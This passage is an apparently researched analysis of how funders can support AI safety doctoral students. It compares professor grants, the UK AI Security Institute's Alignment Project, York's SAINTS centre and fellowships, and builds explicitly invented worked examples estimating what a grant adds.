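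These grants can pay PhD students for work on a project but not for a full four-year degree, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Projects should generally last 6 to 24 months, so a student on a two-year project needs other funding for the remaining two years. PhD students can't lead a project unless the university employs them, which the institute says is not typical.

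An Alignment Project grant can cover wages, equipment, computing, travel and overhead, but not training and development. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* explains that teams should already have the skills they need. An experienced student may learn a lot by doing the research, but a beginner who first needs a course in machine learning would have to find it elsewhere.

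The institute normally pays monthly in arrears and requires reports on agreed milestones. This lets funders notice quickly when a project is in trouble, but it may also discourage a student from spending three months on a promising idea that isn't in the plan. The fund is closed to applications, and the institute said it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants (UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*).

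### The doctoral centre at York

York's centre, known as SAINTS, is the closest thing in AI safety to a training grant. Its money comes from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder. Just before the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, UKRI announced £117 million for 12 doctoral centres in AI, including York's, an average of £9.75 million each. If York got the average, it would have about £160,000 for each student it plans to train, before any contributions from companies and other partners.

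The University of York aims to admit about 12 students a year for five years, or 60 in all, according to its *SAINTS CDT*. The first group started in September 2024. A full-time doctorate takes four years, and the centre pays fees and a stipend.

For 2026–27, the stipend is £31,000 for students who qualify for UK ("home") fees and £21,000 for international students (University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence*). The difference comes from a pilot that pays 500 domestic doctoral students up to £10,000 a year extra, to make a doctorate more attractive to talented graduates (UK government's *TechExpert*). At another centre in the pilot, only home students who start in 2026 get the higher stipend (Northumbria University's *Apply for a PhD*). If York has the same rule, home students who start a year apart could be paid very different amounts for similar work.

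International students can apply, but York has few funded places for them. One call in May 2025 was open only to home-fee applicants with a background in law (University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025)). US federal training grants also limit funding for international students, and more strictly.

#### Choosing students before projects

York chooses students before settling their projects. Under its 2025 rules, applicants didn't need to name a supervisor or write a research proposal, and York told them not to contact the centre's co-investigators, who were involved in selection. Those who passed an initial screening spent a day at York for an interview and team activities with other candidates. York asked for references only after deciding to make an offer. This process should help people with no contacts in the field, whereas a professor hiring for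 a grant may prefer a student they already know.

Prenika Anand, a member of the first cohort at the University of York's SAINTS doctoral centre, recalls in the university's *Applying for SAINTS CDT* (2024) that applicants had to submit a research proposal. Anand had studied digital health and wanted to research AI and ageism. A professor with a grant for a specific machine learning project would have had little reason to fund that research.

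The centre accepts students from subjects including computer science, law, philosophy, sociology and health sciences. Those who can't program attend a boot camp before term starts. Taught courses and teamwork take up much of the first six months, and Anand found the early training suitable for complete beginners in each discipline. Students later work with some of the centre's more than thirty partners, which include companies, regulators and charities. York promised in its bid that each student would have a team of supervisors from several disciplines, with experts from industry, according to UKRI (2023).

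Students agree on their projects with their supervisors, but the choice also depends on the team's approach and on what data or case studies are available. York offers other doctoral places with much less choice. For one on the safety of AI in drones, supported by the defense company Qinetiq, the title was set before anyone applied (University of York's *Safety of AI for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*).

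#### What York means by safety

York's centre has a different emphasis from the private fellowships. Its bid gives the example of a cancer screening service that has to adapt to new medical knowledge and different regions without endangering patients. One of the centre's two themes is how to keep AI systems safe as they and their surroundings change. The other is how people can oversee increasingly autonomous systems, which is closer to the concerns of funders worried about catastrophe.

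A private funder of a centre like this would have to accept that some students will work on hospitals or vehicles, or else pay for places with a narrower remit. But a university can find many more qualified supervisors for a broad remit.

Another UKRI centre, at King's College London and Imperial College London, focuses on one method, symbolic AI, which represents knowledge in explicit statements that people can check (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Training the next generation of experts*). Its four-year program includes training in ethics, a group project with industrial partners and internships (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *PhD programme*). King's proposed a further centre in safe AI in 2023. UKRI invited a full bid but did not include it among the 12 winners, so even a university with an established program can't count on money for new cohorts.

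### Who controls what

| | Open Philanthropy's grant for Liang | Alignment Project | York centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | About 3 | Depends on the project | About 12 a year, 60 in all |
| Length of support | 4 years | Generally 6 to 24 months | 4 years full-time |
| Who picks the student | Usually the supervisor | Usually the supervisor | A panel at the centre |
| Who sets the topic | Liang, who could change direction | The project team, in a proposal the funders approve | Student and supervisors, after the offer |
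| Funder's main check | Talks about every six months | Milestone reports | Choice among competing centre bids |

A funder that gives a grant to a professor has close control over the research, because it can read the proposal, choose the professor and stop paying if the work goes badly. But it has to trust the professor to find good students. With a doctoral centre, the funder chooses a university and a broad subject, and leaves the choice of students and projects to the university. A grant to a professor therefore suits a funder with firm views about which problems matter, while a centre suits one that is unsure which research will turn out to be important and wants people who can work on a range of problems.

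Students at a centre can also change topic or supervisor more easily than students on a professor's grant. At York, the centre pays the stipend, so a student should be able to make either change within the centre's themes without losing pay. A student who moved to another university would probably lose the stipend, unlike an NSF fellow.

### From money to research

Grants to professors can start quickly. Open Philanthropy gave Liang $25,000 in March 2017 for time to work on a proposal, approved the main grant in May and began funding in July. The Alignment Project had a similar timetable, with first applications due on September 10, 2025, and decisions by November 19. Projects would typically start about two weeks after the funders and the university signed an agreement. The awards were announced publicly on February 20, 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's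 international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Such a fast start is realistic only if the professor already has students who can do the work. One applicant complained to the institute that two weeks left no time to recruit anyone. The institute replied that projects could include time for hiring. But a professor who needs a new doctoral student may have to wait for the next admissions round. Because adding students takes longer, the quickest grants are likely to change what current students work on.

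York took much longer. UKRI's panels considered the outline bids in April 2023, and the awards followed at the end of October. York opened applications on December 13 (University of York's *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023)), and students arrived in September 2024. Because their first six months were heavy on coursework, most would have turned mainly to research around March 2025, about 16 months after the award and nearly two years after the outline stage.

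Much of that delay happens only once. York can now admit a new group each September without bidding again, while a professor with two-year grants has to keep applying. But a funder who thinks the next two years will be decisive for AI safety would get little research from a new centre in that time.

### When a supervisor leaves for industry

AI companies hire many of the people who could supervise safety research, and a doctorate takes long enough that a supervisor may leave partway through. The student may then need a new supervisor, new funding and a new topic at once.

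This can happen under the Alignment Project's rules. Its agreement is with the university, and the funding ends if the applicant moves to another university. The lead applicant must also remain an employee of the host organization throughout the grant, so a move to a company would presumably end the funding too, unless the funders accepted a replacement. A student in the second year of a doctorate could therefore lose their pay because the lead applicant changed jobs.

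If a supervisor leaves, a fellow would keep the stipend, and a student at York should too. The York student may also have other supervisors who know the project. York's business school says on its handbook page *Your supervisor* that it should appoint a replacement within two months, and that a member of the student's advisory panel fills in until then. The safe AI centre may have its own rules, and whatever the rules are, the new supervisor may not be an expert in the same problem. If the only person at York who works on that problem has left, the student may still have to change topic.

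A supervisor's departure can also help a student. The supervisor may offer the student an internship or a job, or keep advising them from a company with better access to advanced models. York already includes industry experts in its supervision teams, so it might arrange this more easily than a department where one professor supervises each student.

Funders could reduce the risk without paying for a whole centre. A grant could name a second supervisor from the start and guarantee the student's pay for, say, a year if the first supervisor leaves. That guarantee would be a longer version of MIT's transitional funding. It would cost little if departures are rare, but nobody seems to have published figures on how often departures disrupt doctorates in AI safety.

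### Published outcomes

The closest thing to an outcome for the 2017 grants is that Open Philanthropy renewed Liang's funding. It had said it would base that decision partly on how well his program brought students into the field. In 2021, it gave Stanford another $1.5 million over three years for his work, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*. Open Philanthropy was presumably satisfied, but it doesn't appear to have published how many of Liang's students finished, how many continued in AI safety, or what they would have worked on otherwise.

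The Alignment Project's first grants are too recent to judge. York has no graduates yet, because its first full-time students will not complete four years until 2028. The King's and Imperial centre is older and has reported individual successes, such as a student sharing a best-paper award at a 2023 conference on rationality and knowledge (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Training the next generation of experts*). No one seems to have compared its students with similar students elsewhere.

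UKRI could compare doctoral students in the departments that won a centre with those in the departments that lost, both before and after 2024. It invited 32 universities or groups of universities to submit full bids in 2023 and funded 12, leaving 20 teams that came close to having a centre. The bids covered subjects from music to farming, and some losing departments will have found other money, so the results would be more informative about doctoral centres in general than about AI safety. For AI safety itself, the Alignment Project could check whether the students on the 41 proposals it shortlisted but didn't fund went on to do the same research anyway.

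## How an AI safety funder can estimate what a grant adds

Without a comparison between funded and rejected AI safety students, a funder deciding on a grant today has to make a rough estimate from other evidence. It has three parts:

*value added = change in the funded student's work + value of whatever the freed money pays for − value of the best other use of the grant.*

The first part covers whether the student finishes, what they work on, how good the work is and what they do afterwards. The second accounts for displacement. Without the third part, a funder could justify any grant that did a little good.

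### The price of one more doctorate

The NSF fellowship shows how much the freed money matters. In 2021, an award was worth $138,000 over three years, according to Graddy-Reed and colleagues, and the 2.5-point gain in completion that they estimated amounts to one extra doctorate for every 40 awards. That puts the cost of each extra doctorate at about $5.5 million:

*40 × $138,000 = $5.52 million.*

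Given the margin of error on the 2.5 points, the cost could be anywhere from $3.2 million to $19.7 million. Even the lowest figure is far more than the cost of training someone. A doctorate in accelerator physics costs $300,000 to $400,000 or more, according to *Strategies in Education, Outreach, and Inclusion to Enhance the US Workforce* (2022).

But the $5.5 million figure is misleading, because the students who received honorable mentions had funding too. The 40 awards cover 120 years of student support. Suppose supervisors and departments would otherwise have paid for all of those years at the same price, that a doctorate takes six years of support, and that 80% of students finish. If they spend everything they save on other students, they can support 20 more, of whom 16 will finish.

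| Share of freed money spent on other students | Extra doctorates from 40 awards | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16 + 1 = 17 | $325,000 |
| Half | 8 + 1 = 9 | $613,000 |
| None | 0 + 1 = 1 | $5.5 million |

The best evidence on which row is closest to the truth comes from Shvadron and colleagues, who found that the number of PhDs rose roughly one for one when the government funded more students. Their data cover nearly everyone who has earned a US doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics since 1950. The result suggests that most of the freed money goes back into training students, as in the top row. Taken literally, it could even mean that 40 awards produce nearly 40 more PhDs, but NSF fellows need other money for the rest of their degrees, so $325,000 is a safer estimate than $138,000.

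The finding covers government support of all kinds, including research grants, so it doesn't show that fellowships add more students than assistantships do. A private program that makes ten awards a year might also have a different effect from a federal agency whose funding universities expect to last for decades.

### Where the freed money goes

An older study, *How Would Universities Respond to Increased Federal Support for Graduate Students?* (Ehrenberg, Rees and Brewer, 1993), measured displacement directly by comparing student funding at 200 US universities in fall 1983 and fall 1984. For every 100 more science and engineering students with outside funding, universities supported 22 or 23 fewer with their own money. Only the large research universities seem to have cut back. The reduction per 100 was about 48 students in the physical sciences, 20 in engineering and 10 in the mathematical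 sciences, where it could have been zero.

In the mathematical sciences, universities also cut about 55 of their own fellowships in response to every 100 additional outside fellowships and traineeships. But they supported more students in other ways, mainly through teaching assistantships and tuition waivers, so the total number of students receiving university money did not clearly fall.

These figures probably miss much of the displacement that matters to a fellowship funder, because Ehrenberg and colleagues counted only cuts in the university's own money. They would not have counted the savings when a student's fellowship let a supervisor spend less from a federal research grant. The study is also more than thirty years old and covers only a single year's change.

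Tight budgets may have changed how departments spend the money a grant frees up. Axios' *The shrinking future of Ph.D.s* reported in October 2025 that Harvard was cutting its doctoral places in the sciences by 75%. AAU, an association of US research universities, says that current students whose grants have ended often live on emergency university money and take up places that new students would have had. A department that saves a year's stipend may therefore use it to keep a fifth-year student rather than admit someone new. That could still be very good value, because one or two years of pay would save a whole doctorate if the student would otherwise have quit.

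A research grant costs far more per doctorate because most of the money goes to things other than students. Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, looked at years when Congress gave an energy technology more or less than the US Department of Energy had asked for. Their preliminary estimate is that 10% more funding led to 2% to 4% more dissertations on that technology, or one more dissertation for every $3 million to $6 million. The money also paid for equipment, staff and research at companies and national laboratories, so a funder should count that research as a benefit too. The amount that reaches students also varies between funders. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Federal Funding of Doctoral Recipients*, found that NSF supports more graduate students per dollar than other federal agencies.

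### Two students who apply for the same fellowship

An AI safety funder needs to know how much additional safety research a grant leads to. Counting doctorates isn't enough, because an extra PhD in chemistry does nothing for the funder's goals. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a funder offers a five-year fellowship that costs $300,000. The best alternative use of the money is a grant that would produce two additional years of safety research, starting right away. Anna already has an offer from a professor with a safety grant. Ben has an offer to work on a computer vision project, but he would switch to safety if he had his own funding.

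| Years of safety research | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| With the fellowship | 4.5 | 4 |
| Without it | 4 | 0 |
| Change in the student's work | +0.5 | +4 |
| Added by the freed money | +2 | 0 |
| Best other use of the grant | −2 | −2 |
| Net | +0.5 | +2 |

Anna gains half a year because she no longer has to teach. Most of the benefit of funding her comes from freeing money in her supervisor's safety grant, which the supervisor can use to hire another student. That student does four years of safety research but had a 50% chance of doing the same work elsewhere, so the freed money adds an expected two years. Ben's supervisor also hires someone else, but to work on computer vision, which the funder doesn't value.

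Anna's result depends on her supervisor having time for another student. If not, the freed money adds nothing and her fellowship does worse than the alternative by 1.5 years. A funder usually can't be sure which kind of applicant it has, since Anna has every reason to describe herself as Ben. If a share *q* of the applicants are like Ben and the rest are like Anna with a busy supervisor, the average fellowship beats the alternative only when

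*2q − 1.5(1 − q) > 0, or q > 43%.*

The funder could learn a lot by asking applicants about their existing offers and the terms of any grant that would pay them. It could also give Anna a $50,000 research budget instead of the fellowship. The budget costs a sixth as much, so it has to add only a third of a year of safety research to match the alternative.

The table leaves out what the students do after they graduate. If the fellowship makes Ben 20 percentage points more likely to spend ten years in AI safety after graduating, it adds two more years on average and doubles his net value. Career effects could easily outweigh everything else in the calculation, and they are the hardest part to estimate.

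### Too few supervisors

If few professors can supervise safety research, a funder may pay for more students without getting more safety research. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours has an undated list of 58 possible supervisors, *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community*, where the institute tells its fellows to look for a mentor, has 64 faculty members. Nineteen people are on both lists, so together the lists name about 100 people worldwide. If each took one new safety student a year, an extra fellowship would often only change which student got a place.

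Experienced researchers are also scarce outside universities. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a short mentorship program, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that organizations with enough money still can't take on many junior people because each senior researcher can mentor only a few well. MATS depends on donations to train researchers, so it has some interest in reporting a shortage, but a shortage of mentors also limits how far its own program can grow.

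When a shortage of supervisors limits the field, grants to professors have an advantage over fellowships, provided they bring new professors into the field. Recent evidence from clean energy suggests they can. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, found that scientists who won grants moved closer to the grant's topic than similar scientists who didn't. The shift was largest in a program designed to attract people new to the field, and smaller when NSF made a general call for proposals.

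Paying scientists to change topics may be expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied NIH grants for specific topics and found that it takes a lot of money to get a scientist to change direction even slightly. How close the topic was to a scientist's earlier work mattered much more than the size of the grant, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. A safety funder will therefore probably do better with professors who already work on something close, such as making models robust to attacks, than with famous professors in distant fields. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted scientists who were more productive, which may more than repay the extra cost.

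Researchers find it hard to change direction, which is also an argument for funding students. In *Producing and Steering Researchers* (2022), Dugoua and colleagues distinguish between established researchers who switch topics and new ones choosing their first specialty. A new doctoral student has no specialty to give up. A student with a fellowship could bring a safety project to a professor in a neighboring field who would never have applied for a safety grant, although the professor's advice would then be less expert.

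The two lists also undercount possible supervisors. Safety papers have become much more common at the main machine learning conferences since 2019, and many come from people with no link to a specialist safety organization. A funder could check whether supervisors are scarce by asking applicants how many professors have offered to take them on. A doctoral centre could also spread scarce expertise across more students by pairing one safety expert with a co-supervisor from another field.

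### A five-year degree and fast AI progress

A student who applies this winter will start in fall 2027 and probably finish in 2032 or 2033. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected demand for junior staff who mainly carry out technical work to fall within two to five years, which is before most of these students will graduate. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and they were starting to use AI agents that could build entire software features on their own.

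A funder can put this into the estimate by giving later work less weight. Suppose that each year there is a 15% chance that additional human safety research stops being useful, because AI systems do it better or because the most important decisions have already been made. A year of research that starts *t* years from now is then worth

*0.85^t*

of a year that starts today. The four years of safety research that Ben does during his doctorate, after a first year of courses, fall in value from 4 to about 2.7. The later career benefit falls from 2 to about 0.5. The alternative grant loses little because its two years begin at once, and is still worth 1.85. Ben's net value therefore drops from 4 years to about 1.3.

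A funder who believes in such a high rate should prefer support that produces research soon. A grant to a professor who already has students can do that, as can a fellowship for a third-year doctoral student. A new doctoral centre would be too slow.

But the 15% is invented, and the conclusion depends on it. At 3%, Ben's fellowship keeps most of its value. Fast progress could also make a doctorate more useful. MATS's interviewees thought the hardest people to replace would be those who can choose promising questions and judge whether AI-generated work is good. Most expected researchers who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. A doctorate is one of the few ways to spend years learning to do this, and a student who chooses the topic presumably gets more practice than one who carries out a supervisor's plan.

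A funder could guarantee only two years at first and renew the award if the work still looked useful, with enough notice for the student to find other money if it didn't. That would limit how much the funder spent on work that turned out not to be useful, but it would take away some of the security that makes a fellowship attractive.

### Hiring by AI companies

AI companies can offer students and professors far more than universities pay. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) concluded, from limited data, that demand for people with AI skills seems to be growing faster than US universities can train them.

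When a professor leaves for a company, a fellowship or a doctoral centre protects the student's pay but can do little about the resulting shortage of supervisors. A large grant for staff and computing might persuade some professors to stay, but nobody seems to have tested this with safety researchers.

Students can leave too, and companies pay much more than a $40,000 stipend. A funder that values only work in universities and nonprofits should count only the graduates who stay there. If half of the extra career years in the example were at companies, the career benefit for this funder would fall from 2 years to 1 before any adjustment for AI progress. A funder that thinks safety research has the most effect at companies would count both years, but might see a doctorate as a slow and expensive way to prepare someone for a job they could have taken from the start.

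If companies would train their own safety researchers anyway, a charity that pays for a doctorate may only be saving them money. According to MATS Research, companies often use their existing engineers to fill jobs that put safety methods into commercial products. But companies have little reason to pay for research that criticizes them, or to train the professors who will teach the next group of students, so doctoral funding adds the most when it pays for such work.

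### Computing power and access to models

Students who share a laboratory's computing grant can run larger experiments than fellows with budgets of their own. Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley has roughly $860,000 a year for computing. If 15 people split that equally, each would get about $57,000, compared with the $10,000 that the Future of Life Institute gives its fellows for all expenses. Students can also take turns using more than an equal share, so one can run a large experiment in March and another in June.

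For expensive experiments, a grant to a laboratory or centre works better than a fellowship alone. But a funder could also give fellows their own stipends and let them apply to a shared computing budget for large experiments. This would preserve their freedom to change supervisors, which they would partly lose if one professor controlled all the computing power.

Plenty of useful work, including theory and many experiments on small models, needs little computing power. In those areas, an extra $50,000 would be better spent on another year of a student's time than on computing. The funder can ask applicants what they would do with a larger budget and weigh their answers against the cost of supporting one more person.

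MATS's interviewees said that researchers outside the leading companies cannot study how to build safety measures into commercial systems. A fix that reduces harmful answers may also make the model worse at coding or following instructions, and only the company can test it against everything else its product has to do. For this work, an internship or a formal agreement with a company would add more than a larger stipend, and a centre with industry partners may be able to arrange either more easily. But a student who relies on a company for access may be less willing to publish results that embarrass it.

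### Short mentorship programs

A funder could also spend the money on programs that last months rather than years. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from April 2026, projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships this year. If each spent three months on research, together they would do 500 to 625 years of work. The roughly 80 people who have won doctoral fellowships from the three main private funders would do about 400 years of work if each spent five years on research.

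Short programs have advantages when AI progress is fast. They produce some research within the year, and a funder can change the topics with every new group. They also let people find out whether they like safety research before they spend five years on it. MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and that 10% founded an organization in the field. But these figures could be largely a selection effect, since many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also warns that MATS is unusually prestigious and may place its alumni in jobs more successfully than other programs do.

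Hiring managers and others whom MATS interviewed said that three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision. A doctorate makes this much clearer and allows time for projects that fail at first. Short programs also rely on the same scarce senior researchers as doctoral programs. A professor who mentors four people over the summer may have less time for doctoral students in the fall, and a funder that pays for both should take that into account.

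The two can also work together. Mentors who have watched people do research for three months know more about them than a panel that reads their two-page plans, and could recommend the best for a doctoral fellowship. The funder would still have to ask how each would otherwise pay for a doctorate. Many, like Anna, will have offers from safety professors after a good summer in a safety program. The fellowship would add more for those whose only offer is a job on an unrelated project.
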